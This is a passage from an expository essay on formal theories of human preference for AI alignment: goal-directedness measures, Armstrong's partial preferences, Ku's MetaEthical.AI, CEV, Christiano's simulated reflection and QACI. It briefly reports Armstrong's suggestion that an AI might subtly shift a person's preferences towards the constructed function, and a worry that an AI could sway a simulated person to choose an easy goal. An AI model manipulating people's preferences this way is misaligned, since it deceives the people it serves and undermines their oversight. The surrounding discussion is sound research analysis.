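Here π_β(action) is the predicted probability of the action that the system takes, and n is the number of available actions.

In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8 and has an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing has an average of −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Multiplying U by ten changes neither score, because a smaller β compensates. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, as does any system that cannot affect what U measures.

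A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's performance, good or bad, is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance, which would amount to assuming that agents usually succeed.

When the utility function is unknown, a system's MEG is the highest score over a set of candidate functions. This brings back the objection about made-to-measure functions, since any deterministic system perfectly maximises some function of its own actions. The paper's answer is to measure goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. An observer must then choose which variables to include, and the score may be misleadingly low if she leaves out one that the system's goal depends on.

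They tested the measure in a small grid world with a goal, a cliff and wind. As they made an agent's actions more random, its MEG fell towards zero. As they enlarged the goal area, MEG for the enlarged goal also fell, because more policies do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. MEG over all candidate goals stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal just as well. A high score can therefore point to a narrower goal than the one the designers built the agent to pursue.

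MEG also does not easily separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, a mouse that wants cheese next week will also appear to want whatever it must secure tomorrow to get the cheese. They suggest that causal tests, which examine how behaviour changes when circumstances change, might help distinguish a system's true goals from spurious ones.

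Xu and Rivera measure goal-directedness without identifying a goal. They compare how likely a policy is under two random procedures. One picks a policy directly, and the other picks a reward function and then a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. A policy counts as more goal-directed the more likely it is under the second procedure relative to the first. In simulated worlds with ten states, the most useful clue to goal-directedness was whether a policy stayed in the same state, since goal-directed policies tended to keep moving and to keep more states within reach.

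They also adapted the idea to a language model, Llama 2, and trained a classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether its training had rewarded a single word or every word in a text. The classifier worked fairly well on a second set of texts, but this shows only that different kinds of training leave different traces in the model, which is weak evidence that it has goals.

### Kosoy's definition

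Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of pursuing it. The rules of chess and the aim of winning fit on a page, but a program that plays as well as a grandmaster is long, slow or both. A goal is a good explanation of a system's behaviour when it is much simpler than any method of achieving it as well as the system does.

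Her definition makes this exact. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ for which every policy π′ that would do at least as well as π satisfies:

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

C measures complexity, which can include computing time and memory as well as program length. D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior ζ₀, which favours simple environments. So g is the complexity that remains after subtracting the terms for the goal and the beliefs.

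A function U tailored to reward exactly what a policy does must contain a description of that policy, so U is about as complex as the policy and g is close to zero. A commenter objected that every policy has such a function, with almost no added complexity. Kosoy replied that her definition disregards these functions for that reason, and that a policy counts as intelligent only if some much simpler function also explains it.

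A related formula of hers gives probabilities to the possible utility functions of a program G:

P(U | G) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_π∼ξ [U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U, ⌈G⌉ is the program's code, and G* is the policy it actually follows. U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility that would result if the program followed π instead, and ξ is a distribution over random policies. The formula favours simple utility functions on which G* does better than almost any policy drawn from ξ.

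We can apply it to the lamp controller, using the earlier priors in place of 2^(−K(U)) and making all four settings equally likely under ξ. Only the actual setting, one of the four, keeps the light that steady, so the prior for steady light is multiplied by four. Three of the four settings keep the lamp on at least as well as the actual one, so the prior for lamp on is multiplied by only 4/3. The resulting probabilities are 0.5 for steady light, 0.2 each for lamp on and indifferent, and 0.1 for made to measure. Oesterheld's method ranked the four functions in nearly the same order.

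The choice of ξ can matter as much as the choice of prior. Suppose a program only prints a thousand zeros. If ξ picks each digit by tossing a coin, the program beats almost every random policy at the simple goal of printing zeros, so the formula assigns it a strong preference for them. If ξ favours simple programs, one that prints only zeros comes up often, so the program's success is no longer unusual and the formula no longer assigns it a strong preference. The second choice is closer to Kosoy's definition of g, and it is better if the aim is to avoid attributing preferences to objects like rocks.

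These methods differ most on the thermostat. If a thermostat always makes the right choice between heating and not heating, its MEG is 0.69 per decision, the same as for a perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues place it on the border between agent and device. Its g under Kosoy's definition is close to zero, because a rule for switching on the heating is about as simple as the goal of a warm room. A real mouse that finds food in unfamiliar places would score higher, and a person presumably much higher.

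Changing the programming language shifts Kosoy's g by no more than a fixed amount. That amount could be larger than anything we could measure in a thermostat, but it matters less for a system as complicated as a person. Her approach is therefore most reliable for complicated agents such as people, whose preferences matter most to us. However, the shortest description of a function is in general impossible to compute.

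### From any agent to a utility function

In an online discussion about designing safe AI, one participant proposed a mathematical operator that would take any agent and return its utility function. The input could be a complete record of a brain or just a collection of chat logs. The operator would not be specific to humans, so it would work equally well on an animal, an alien or another AI. The participant suggested choosing the utility function on which the agent most clearly outperforms a random agent, perhaps with extra weight for simple functions. This method is close to Kosoy's formula.

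One critic asked how anyone would get from a file of neurons and their connections to a utility function. Another replied that people do not follow a utility function, so the operator would construct something that is not there. People's preferences can be intransitive, shift with the wording of a question and change under social pressure. A third argued that many such operators are possible, that they would give different answers for the same person, and that we would need human values to determine which one was right.

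The proposer answered that Deep Blue, the chess computer, often played imperfect moves but still aimed to win. In the same way, intransitive choices might show only that a person pursues her goals badly. The critic who had denied that people follow a utility function responded that nothing known about the brain suggests we have a hidden, consistent utility function that we follow poorly. The proposer held that the operator's answer should be stable for intelligent agents, even if not for simple ones, but admitted to having no final formula.

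The Deep Blue example is less helpful than it seems, because we already know that engineers built Deep Blue to win and can recognise its bad moves by that standard. With a person, the operator would have to work out the goal and the mistakes at the same time.

Suppose a dieter makes 1,000 choices about food, keeping to her diet in 900 and breaking it in the 100 that come late in the evening. One utility function counts the choices that keep to the diet. A second counts those that keep to it by day and break it late in the evening. If ξ makes each choice by a fair coin toss, a random policy does at least as well as she does with a probability of about 2⁻⁵³⁵ on the first function and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ on the second. Kosoy's formula then favours the second function, which implies that she wants the snacks, unless that function takes about 465 more bits to describe. A clause about evenings needs far fewer.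 If ξ instead gives more weight to simple policies, the second function's better fit is roughly cancelled by its longer description, and the two score nearly the same. Neither version of ξ favours the dieter's own view that the snacks are lapses.

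## Preference built from judgements inside the mind

Whether the dieter's late snacks are lapses may depend on what she is thinking when she eats them. She may be picturing her regret the next morning and eat the cake anyway, or she may be thinking only of the cake. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. If preferences lie in a person's mental processes, two people who behave alike can still prefer different things. In the poker example, what Alice wants would then depend on whether she imagines winning Bob's money or pleasing him.

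### Partial preferences

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour alone cannot determine preferences, published a research programme for finding them inside the mind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people would supply the assumptions and definitions, and an AI would do most of the inferring of what someone prefers.

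The programme starts from partial preferences, which are single comparisons that a person makes inside a limited mental model of a situation, changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. "I wish I were rich" is one, and *Simple and composite partial preferences* adds examples such as judging one painting better than another. Armstrong accepts that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption. The assumption avoids the theorem because it relies on people's mental models, which can differ even when their behaviour is the same.

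Armstrong needed several attempts to make the definition exact. In *Partial preferences and models*, he divides the variables that describe a world into a foreground, which the person is thinking about, and a background, which she is not. A partial preference picks two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and holds that:

for every background z, the world (y⁺, z) is better than the world (y⁻, z).

*Toy model piece 4: partial preferences re-re-visited* gives the example of preferring a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin when everything else is equal. But Armstrong noted in *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* that a comparison of two fixed values cannot express "the more people smile, the better the world is". He later redefined a partial preference as a preorder, a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared. A preorder covers these cases, though he finds it a less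 intuitive picture of how people think.

### From comparisons to a utility function

People have only a few mental models in mind at any moment, so Armstrong also counts the judgements they would make if asked a short question, which he calls a one-step hypothetical. The question has to be short because a long story can create the preference it was meant to detect. Some short questions still trigger several preferences at once. One example is whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them die. The procedure has to separate the reaction to such a question into simple comparisons.

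An AI would then work out what the person's concepts refer to by checking which features of the world vary with which states of her brain. It would weight each partial preference by its strength, giving less weight to preferences about remote situations such as heaven and hell. It would also group similar preferences and extend them to new cases, so that a fear of being mugged in one alley becomes a general aversion to violence and theft.

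The next step adds meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as "I want to be more generous". These raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. The last step combines everything into a utility function for that person at roughly that time. Armstrong wants a utility function because it is easier to apply to new situations and less likely to change when an agent modifies itself.

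The procedure removes mistakes of fact but not bad values, so if a man is cruel, his utility function will reflect his cruelty. If he wants to date someone only because he wrongly believes it would make him happy and respected, the resulting utility function will value happiness and respect but not the date.

### A worked example

Suppose that late one evening the dieter has three partial preferences:

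- She prefers eating nothing to eating cake, because of her diet (weight 3).
- She prefers cake to fruit, because it tastes better (weight 6).
- She prefers fruit to eating nothing, because she doesn't want to lie awake hungry (weight 1).

A person might prefer cake to fruit with weight 6, having nothing to cake with weight 3, and fruit to having nothing with weight 1. These preferences form a cycle. Armstrong's original method was a weighted sum, in which each preference adds half its weight to the better option and subtracts half from the worse one. Cake ranks first with 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, followed by having nothing with 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and fruit with 0.5 − 3 = −2.5.

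In *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences*, Armstrong rejected this method because an option can gain simply by being compared with more bad options. Suppose someone prefers A to both B and C, and B to C, D and E, each with a weight of 1. The sum gives A and B the same utility, even though she prefers A to B. If she also prefers B to a sixth option, F, B moves ahead of A.

His new method treats each weight as a target for the gap between two utilities, and picks the utilities that come closest to all the targets. When every preference compares two options, it minimises:

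Σ wᵢ · [wᵢ − (U(better) − U(worse))]²

The weight wᵢ appears twice. Inside the brackets it is the size of the gap, and outside it is how much missing that gap matters. Armstrong grants that these could differ in other agents but thinks that they usually go together in humans. If we leave out the outer weight, the dieter's result changes:

| Rule | Nothing | Cake | Fruit | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
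| Weighted sum | 1.00 | 1.50 | −2.50 | Cake |
| Closest fit without the outer weight | 0.67 | 1.00 | −1.67 | Cake |
| Closest fit with the outer weight (Armstrong's rule) | 2.15 | 1.37 | −3.52 | Nothing |

All three rules use the same judgements and the same weights. Whether the cake is a lapse depends on which rule the theorist chooses.

A meta-preference can make the three rules agree. Suppose the dieter has a wish, with a weight of 2, to care less about taste. In a toy model of a sorting robot, Armstrong subtracts the weight of such a wish from that of the preference it opposes. Doing the same here lowers the weight of taste from 6 to 4, and all three rules then rank eating nothing first. But subtraction is also the theorist's choice. If each unit of the wish reduced the weight of taste by only 5 per cent, it would fall to 5.4, and the first two rules would still rank cake first.

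### Objections to Armstrong's programme

The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose one meta-preference takes 2 off the weight of taste, because the dieter distrusts her cravings, and another doubles it, because she doesn't want a joyless life. If the subtraction comes first, taste has a weight of 8 and Armstrong's rule gives no choice, but if the doubling comes first, the weight is 10 and the rule gives cake. Armstrong would avoid this problem by combining meta-preferences of the same level before applying them, but someone must then decide how to combine a doubling with a subtraction. He has no settled treatment for meta-preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to give simple meta-preferences less weight, which is itself simple.

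Armstrong accepts that the procedure constructs a utility function instead of discovering one. When he ranked the Star Wars films by a similar process, he found that his ranking had not existed until he made it and could have turned out differently. He aims for an adequate result and hopes that most of the arbitrary choices will not matter much. For example, a strong general preference against killing everyone should keep any reasonable version of the procedure away from that outcome. The dieter's case gives this hope some support, since every rule ranks fruit last and the rules disagree only about two options with similar scores. However, a machine that always picks the top option will do so even when the scores are close.

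Finding the models is harder. One critic predicted that most neuroscientists would say they cannot identify such models in a brain and will not be able to within ten years. The critic added that someone who imagines another person's thoughts has a model of that person's judgements in her own brain, and a theory must not count those judgements as hers. Armstrong replied that reading models directly from the brain is close to science fiction for now. He sees the definition mainly as a guide to using ordinary evidence. For example, what people say they want is good evidence when they have no reason to lie.

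*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that much of the difficulty is hidden in eliciting partial preferences, because an AI must recover the model behind each judgement as well as the judgement itself. An AI trained only to predict people would tend to describe them in more detail than the description in which they have values. The critique also questions using meta-preferences, since people often endorse principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI followed them.

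Another commenter valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend such a preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet. By the time of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he was working on how goals should carry over when an agent's model of the world changes.

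### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI gives more authority to a person's standards for deciding what to value. Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents it as computer code for an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and every adult human brain in it. The model describes how each part affects the others. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) outlines the method's four main steps.

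1. Find the decision algorithm that the brain implements. This requires a translation from brain states into beliefs and desires that passes a consistency test. Translating the brain's present state and running the algorithm one step must give the same result as running the brain one step and then translating. Among the algorithms that pass, Ku favours those that summarise the brain's workings compactly, have coherent beliefs, pursue their desires sensibly and explain as much of the brain as possible.
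2. Work out what the beliefs and desires are about. The simplest ones refer to the person's own sensations. Others combine these by logic and causation, as in "the cause of this sensation".
3. Simulate every way the person might continue from now on, and combine the values of all these continuations. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if it meets the person's own standards for what to value, and if nothing else has distorted her values on the way.
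4. Express each person's resulting utility function in terms of things in the world, and combine the functions of all the brains.

Ku's normative assumption is the requirement to pursue desires sensibly, which excludes the anti-rational explanation of the woman with the umbrella. The third step uses higher-order norms to correct desires. If the dieter's own standards give no weight to cravings, a future in which she reasons her way out of wanting cake counts heavily, while one in which an advertisement makes her want it more counts for little. Ku holds that ordinary desires matter little unless the standards people use in reflection endorse them, whereas in Armstrong's programme a strong craving can outweigh a weakly held standard.

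One commenter asked how to recognise a distortion, since what is a bias in one person may be a taste in another. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. This definition uses no one else's standards, but the result depends on correctly identifying the person's standards in the brain.

A critic in the discussion of Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021) suggested that preferences belong to our model of a person rather than to the person. Ku answered that a physical state that plays the right role really is a desire. The critic then argued that this role extends outside the head, since the same thermostat switch serves opposite goals depending on whether it controls a heater or an air conditioner. On Ku's account, such simple systems refer only to their own sensory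 states. A mind refers to outside things if it reasons about the causes of its sensations in a way that makes its behaviour better explained by taking it to refer to those things. The critic asked for whom the explanation is better, since a being that could calculate the motion of every particle would predict people perfectly without mentioning desires. The critic would want to tell such a being to model people by their own standards.

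A commenter noticed that Ku's utility functions were only ordinal, and Ku agreed that they should rank lotteries, not just outcomes. Ku also accepts that the calculation would take an astronomically long time, and that its measure of complexity can't be computed exactly and would have to be approximated. About 42 per cent of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones.

### Wei Dai's two-part mind

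Wei Dai proposed a test for methods like these in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009). He imagined an agent with an unconscious part, the master, and a conscious part, the slave. The master wants health, sex, status and power but cannot act. It controls the slave through pleasure and pain and by changing what the slave values. The slave chooses every action. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever the master has made it value, but it does not know why its interests change. For example, it may love number theory for years while that brings status, then suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics.

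This agent's choices conflict over its lifetime, so Bernheim and Rangel's method would leave mathematics and politics unranked if it treated the date of each choice as an ancillary condition. Kosoy's formula, applied to the same lifetime, would probably identify the unconscious part's preference for status, because that one simple goal explains both careers.

Armstrong's method gives a utility function for a particular time, so during the mathematical years it would mostly reflect the conscious part's love of number theory. It could also include the desire for status if the unconscious part compares outcomes in mental models, since Armstrong allows for subconscious partial preferences. If the unconscious part works more like a reflex, he would leave that desire out, because he doesn't count reflexes as values. Even if the desire is included, the conscious part may have a meta-preference against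 caring about status, which would lower the desire's weight.

Ku's method could give either answer. If the decision algorithm covers the whole brain, the unconscious part's changes to the agent's values may count as higher-order decisions, in which case the result will favour status and power. If the algorithm covers only the conscious part, the same changes are distortions, and the result will reflect the standards that part uses to judge its own values. Ku's preference for explaining as much of the brain as possible seems to favour the whole-brain reading. The method would then assign the agent a utility function that its conscious part might not recognise and could well reject.

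Armstrong expects ordinary people to resist in a similar way. He thinks that if a machine told someone what she really preferred, she would almost inevitably disagree. He suggests involving her in the construction and, if the result is safe, even letting the AI subtly shift her preferences towards it. A commenter objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. It would also be harder to say that the method reports her preferences, because the AI would have partly caused her later agreement.

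### Groups without a single mind

Both programmes handle groups by examining each member and then combining the results. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong treats the combination as a separate problem and doubts that a weighted sum is enough, partly because many people have preferences about how others should behave. Ku combines individual utility functions as the last step. Because Ku's inputs are adult brains, infants and animals contribute nothing of their own.

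Applying either method directly to a group would require a group equivalent of a mental model. In a firm, this might be a report in which the board compares two factories while keeping prices and wages fixed. Such a comparison resembles a partial preference. The money the board would spend to get the better factory could serve as a weight, and the firm's constitution could supply meta-preferences. Ku's consistency test could also apply to a firm, since the test concerns causes and effects and does not require neurons.

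Humanity has no such report and no board to write one. Many people have mental models in which humanity does better or worse, as when someone wishes we had returned to the Moon sooner. The comparison is about humanity, but it is a partial preference of the person who makes it.

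## Preference as what one would want after ideal reflection

An idealised preference is what an agent would want after gaining knowledge and reflecting under specified good conditions. Many philosophers hold that this is what a person really prefers. For example, someone who wishes humanity had returned to the Moon sooner might change her mind on learning what the missions would have cost. On this view, even a sincere wish can be a mistake, judged by what the person herself would want under those conditions.

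### Ideal advisers

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings all the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, and a desire is rational if it survives this process. A man who fears every dog because one bit him as a child might lose the fear after thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite. The test uses no judgement about which desires are good, so a cruel desire counts as rational if it survives.

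But a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. For example, her ignorant self may need a guidebook that she has no use for. In 1986, Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

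David Lewis gave a similar account of value in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). To value something, he suggested, is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire her drug without desiring to desire it, in which case she doesn't value it. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Lewis's "we" covers the speaker and people with similar dispositions, so different populations could have different values.

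### Coherent extrapolated volition

These philosophers were mainly concerned with what is good or valuable. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wanted a goal for a very powerful AI, and applied the idea to everyone alive. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. An AI would extrapolate such volitions from a model of each person's mind, imagining that people had changed in four ways:

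- They know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster or better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the decision, it is not part of Fred's volition.
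- They have grown up further together. People change through living with others, so the AI must extrapolate them in company.

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is high when a person could plausibly end up wanting several different things. Muddle is high when her wishes contradict each other, as when she would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to her present self. Fred's volition about the diamond is close to him, but his volition about Steve would take more explaining.

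The AI acts only on goals on which people's volitions cohere. Coherence rises with the number of people who agree and the strength of their wishes, and falls with opposition, though muddled opposition counts for less. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. If the AI multiplied numbers by strength, each member of the minority would have to care six times as much as each member of the majority to balance them. But Yudkowsky gives no formula or scale for comparing strength between people.

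Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

When the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait. If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem for a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely, and it must not guess. Whether humanity's volitions would agree enough for the AI to do anything is a separate question.

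Yudkowsky intends CEV only as a starting point. The AI would work out what procedure people would want in place of CEV, which might be a constitution, another AI or no AI. Two days after writing the essay, he worried that his rules about agreement would make large improvements too difficult, because people would have to compromise even on whether to stop compromising. He kept the rules as suggestions for a later system.

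He also rejected a simpler plan, in which the AI extrapolates each person separately and grants each her own wish. The programmers would then have to set the rules for how individuals affect each other, and any mistake would be permanent. A collective procedure can hand power to individuals later, but individuals who each control only their own share can't change the rules for everyone. Extrapolating an infant separately might also produce something very strange, because a six-month-old's mind may contain no aim of becoming an adult human.

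Yudkowsky leaves much of this undefined. He calls the central calculation "something complicated" and says that his definitions of spread, muddle and distance are ad hoc. The AI's conclusions would shape the future it has to predict, and he had not found an order of calculation that avoids an endless loop. He considered appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it, but did not decide whether this was necessary. He also accepts that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He would be satisfied with any of them if people lived well there, so the result could depend on the programmers' choices as well as on what humanity wants.

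### Nesov's two definitions

In 2009 and 2010, Vladimir Nesov tried to say what kind of mathematical object a preference is. By preference he meant what a person would want on reflection with unlimited computing power, which she may never find out, rather than what she likes, chooses or believes she wants.

Nesov first defined two agents as having the same preference if they agree on what should be done in each state of knowledge. The definition doesn't mention the outside world, so Nesov doesn't have to translate a person's values whenever her picture of the world changes. A critic asked whether a religious man with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of his body in the hope of later revival. Under Nesov's definition he could, because the same preference can be to refuse in the state where he believes in souls and to sign up in the state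 where he doesn't.

The critic then raised the case of a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips. For Nesov, an agent's state includes everything about its mind. A person put in the AI's state would therefore want paperclips, and the AI put in the person's state would want whatever the person wants. It seems to follow that all agents have the same preference.

Nesov's repair was to separate the agent who judges from the state that it judges. Let J(A, s) be what agent A holds should be done by an agent in state s. Then:

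A and B have the same preference if and only if J(A, s) = J(B, s) for every state s.

A person may judge that an agent in the paperclip maximiser's state should switch itself off, while the maximiser judges that such an agent should make more paperclips. They disagree about the same state, so their preferences differ.

The repair requires each agent to judge states it may not understand. The critic pointed out that someone with a crude picture of the world would be judging what a better-informed agent should do, and asked whether the judge needed infinite resources too. Nesov had no method for finding J in a real person. He thought that a record of her behaviour would probably not be enough and that one would have to examine the inner workings of her mind, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem later suggested. Another critic asked how to tell a true preference from an error caused by limited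 computing power or faulty hardware. Nesov answered that people care about the world, so a machine with their preference would care whether its own hardware was working. This explains why such a machine would guard against future faults, but it doesn't help separate the faults from the preferences in a human brain.

His second definition uses formal logic. The agent reasons in a mathematical theory to which Nesov adds two symbols, A for the action it actually takes and U for the utility that actually results. The axioms that define A describe the agent, and the axioms that define U are its preference. The agent tries to prove statements of the form:

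[A = X ⇒ U = Y]

The agent tries to prove statements of the form "if my action is X, utility is Y". When its time runs out, it takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility.

Suppose action 1 is taking box 1 and action 2 is taking box 2. The axioms define U as 1 if the agent takes the box with the diamond and 0 otherwise. They also specify that the diamond is in box 1 if 91 is prime and in box 2 if it is not. The agent finds that 91 = 7 × 13, proves [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1], and takes box 2. Its preference was exact from the beginning, but it had to work out what the preference implied.

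The agent must not prove in advance which action it will take. If it could prove that A = 2, then "A = 1" would be false, and a false statement implies anything. It could then prove [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000], take box 1 to get the imaginary reward, and contradict its own proof. Nesov avoids this by limiting how much the agent can prove before it acts.

In this theory, the agent derives an ordinary utility function. This is a function F for which the agent can prove F(A) = U and can work out F(X) for every possible action X. There can be only one such function over the possible actions. If two such functions F and G gave different numbers for an action X, taking X would make U equal to both numbers, and the agent would have proved that X leads to a contradiction.

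The definition allows U to be anything one can state in axioms, including a count of paperclips. It therefore specifies the form of preferences but not which axioms describe a particular person.

### Christiano's simulated person

One way to supply the axioms is to define utility as the result of a person's reflection. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses this in one line, where w is a possible world:

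U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned a similar idea into an exact definition in 2012. According to the discussion of his post *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, it has three parts:

1. H is a mathematical model of one person's brain. A search through possible models finds one that explains a set of brain scans.
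2. T is an imaginary computer with unlimited power, which the simulated person can use for as long as she likes.
3. U is the number that the person finally produces with the help of T. The AI's goal is to make this number as high as possible.

The person could begin by making herself a pleasant place to work and creating colleagues. With unlimited computing power, she could study simulated worlds and even the AI's own reasoning before settling on U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state and very hard to calculate. The AI could reason about the likely result without running the simulation. In the same way, we can't calculate U, but we can be fairly confident that torturing people would lower it. Whether an AI with limited computing power could reason this way reliably is a separate problem.

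Christiano (2012) thought that the definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing how to find it.

Commenters on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* worried that the person might go mad or become resentful during all that time, or might fill her world with pleasures and never return to the task. She would soon realise that she was in a hypothetical situation, and Christiano admitted that this would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. If people's true values are partly selfish, she might tell the AI to look after her and her simulated companions instead of the rest of us. One commenter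 also feared that the AI would influence her to choose a U that was easy to maximise. Another replied that the simulation should take no input from the AI until its inhabitants know how to handle it safely.

*extrapolating values without outsourcing* raises the more basic objection that Christiano leaves the hard work to simulated people. The post recommends identifying the procedure humans use to make decisions, improving it by its own standards and giving the AI the resulting utility function. Ku's MetaEthical.AI follows much the same plan. This plan requires a theory of what improvement means, whereas Christiano's simulated person can look for such a theory herself, though his method relies on her finding the right one.

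### QACI

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), replaces the single long simulation with many short ones. *the QACI alignment plan* connects it with CEV. A person actually receives a file containing a question, works on it for a limited time and saves an answer in a second file. The AI's goal then depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question.

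A later question can ask what utility function the AI should maximise. If that is too hard for one interval, the person can write down her progress and ask for a new interval that starts with her notes. A chain of intervals could amount to centuries of thought, but each version of her works no longer than the original person did, which removes the boredom and some of the risk of madness. Her values could still drift, because each version sees only the notes that the previous one chose to pass on.

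The AI must also be able to find the two files in a mathematical description of the whole world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function called a carver, which splits a world into the question and everything else, and can replace that question with another. There are many ways to carve up a world, and most produce garbage when applied to a different one. The hope is that the carvings that work for both question and answer will agree often enough to outweigh the rest. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson write out the mathematics in full and believe they have filled in most of the critical details.

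QACI does not require the AI to find a utility function in anyone's brain, so it depends less than Kosoy's approach on a correct theory of where preferences lie. Its result still depends on who the person is and what she reads on her first day.

### Different orders, different endpoints

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no one could gain all the relevant knowledge without distorting her judgement. To know what a life is like, one may have to live it. But a devout Amish woman's experience may depend partly on not knowing any other way of life, so someone who remembered years in a city could not have it. If a person lived the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Sobel doubted that she could compare the lives fairly if she instead forgot each one before starting the next and then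 recovered all the memories at once.

A simple model shows why the order matters. Let w, from 0 to 1, be the strength of a woman's preference for monastery life over city life, and suppose w starts at 0.5, meaning she has no preference. A month in a monastery moves w halfway to 1, and a month in the city moves it halfway to 0.

| Order | After first month | After second month | She then prefers |
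|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery, city | 0.75 | 0.375 | The city |
| City, monastery | 0.25 | 0.625 | The monastery |

Both future selves have had the same experiences, so requiring full information doesn't favor either one. More time doesn't help either, because if she keeps alternating, w settles into a cycle of 2/3 after each month in the monastery and 1/3 after each month in the city.

One reply is that reflection should go on until the person's values settle. This works if experience changes her less and less over time. If the first month moves her halfway, the second a third of the way, the third a quarter and so on, w returns to 0.5 after every pair of months, in whichever order she takes them. Whether real people change this way is a question for psychology, and there is no direct evidence about reflection that lasts for centuries.

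Another reply is to count only the preferences on which all her future selves agree. Neither order makes her want to spend her life in prison, so she can definitely prefer both the monastery and the city to prison while having no preference between them. This treats the disagreement as a gap, like the one between the pyramids and the panda. Yudkowsky takes a similar view when he asks the AI to keep options open where the spread is high. Ku instead combines the values of a person's possible futures, and if the two orders counted equally, they would average to 0.5, a tie. Treating the disagreement as a gap seems better, because a free month's rent in the city would break a tie but would not make her two future selves agree. But a person whose future selves disagree about many things would have few definite preferences.

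### Which self has authority

Even if every order led to the same endpoint, a person could ask why she should care what her idealised self wants. Connie Rosati raised this question in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), arguing that acquiring so much knowledge and experience would change a person's character as well as her opinions. Her idealised self's reactions might then have no more authority for her than a stranger's.

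Railton answers that the informed self acts as an adviser, so her new tastes matter only if she wants them for the actual self. But the adviser may not be sympathetic. Sobel suggested that she might view her former, limited self as we would view a future self with severe brain damage, and think that self better off dead.

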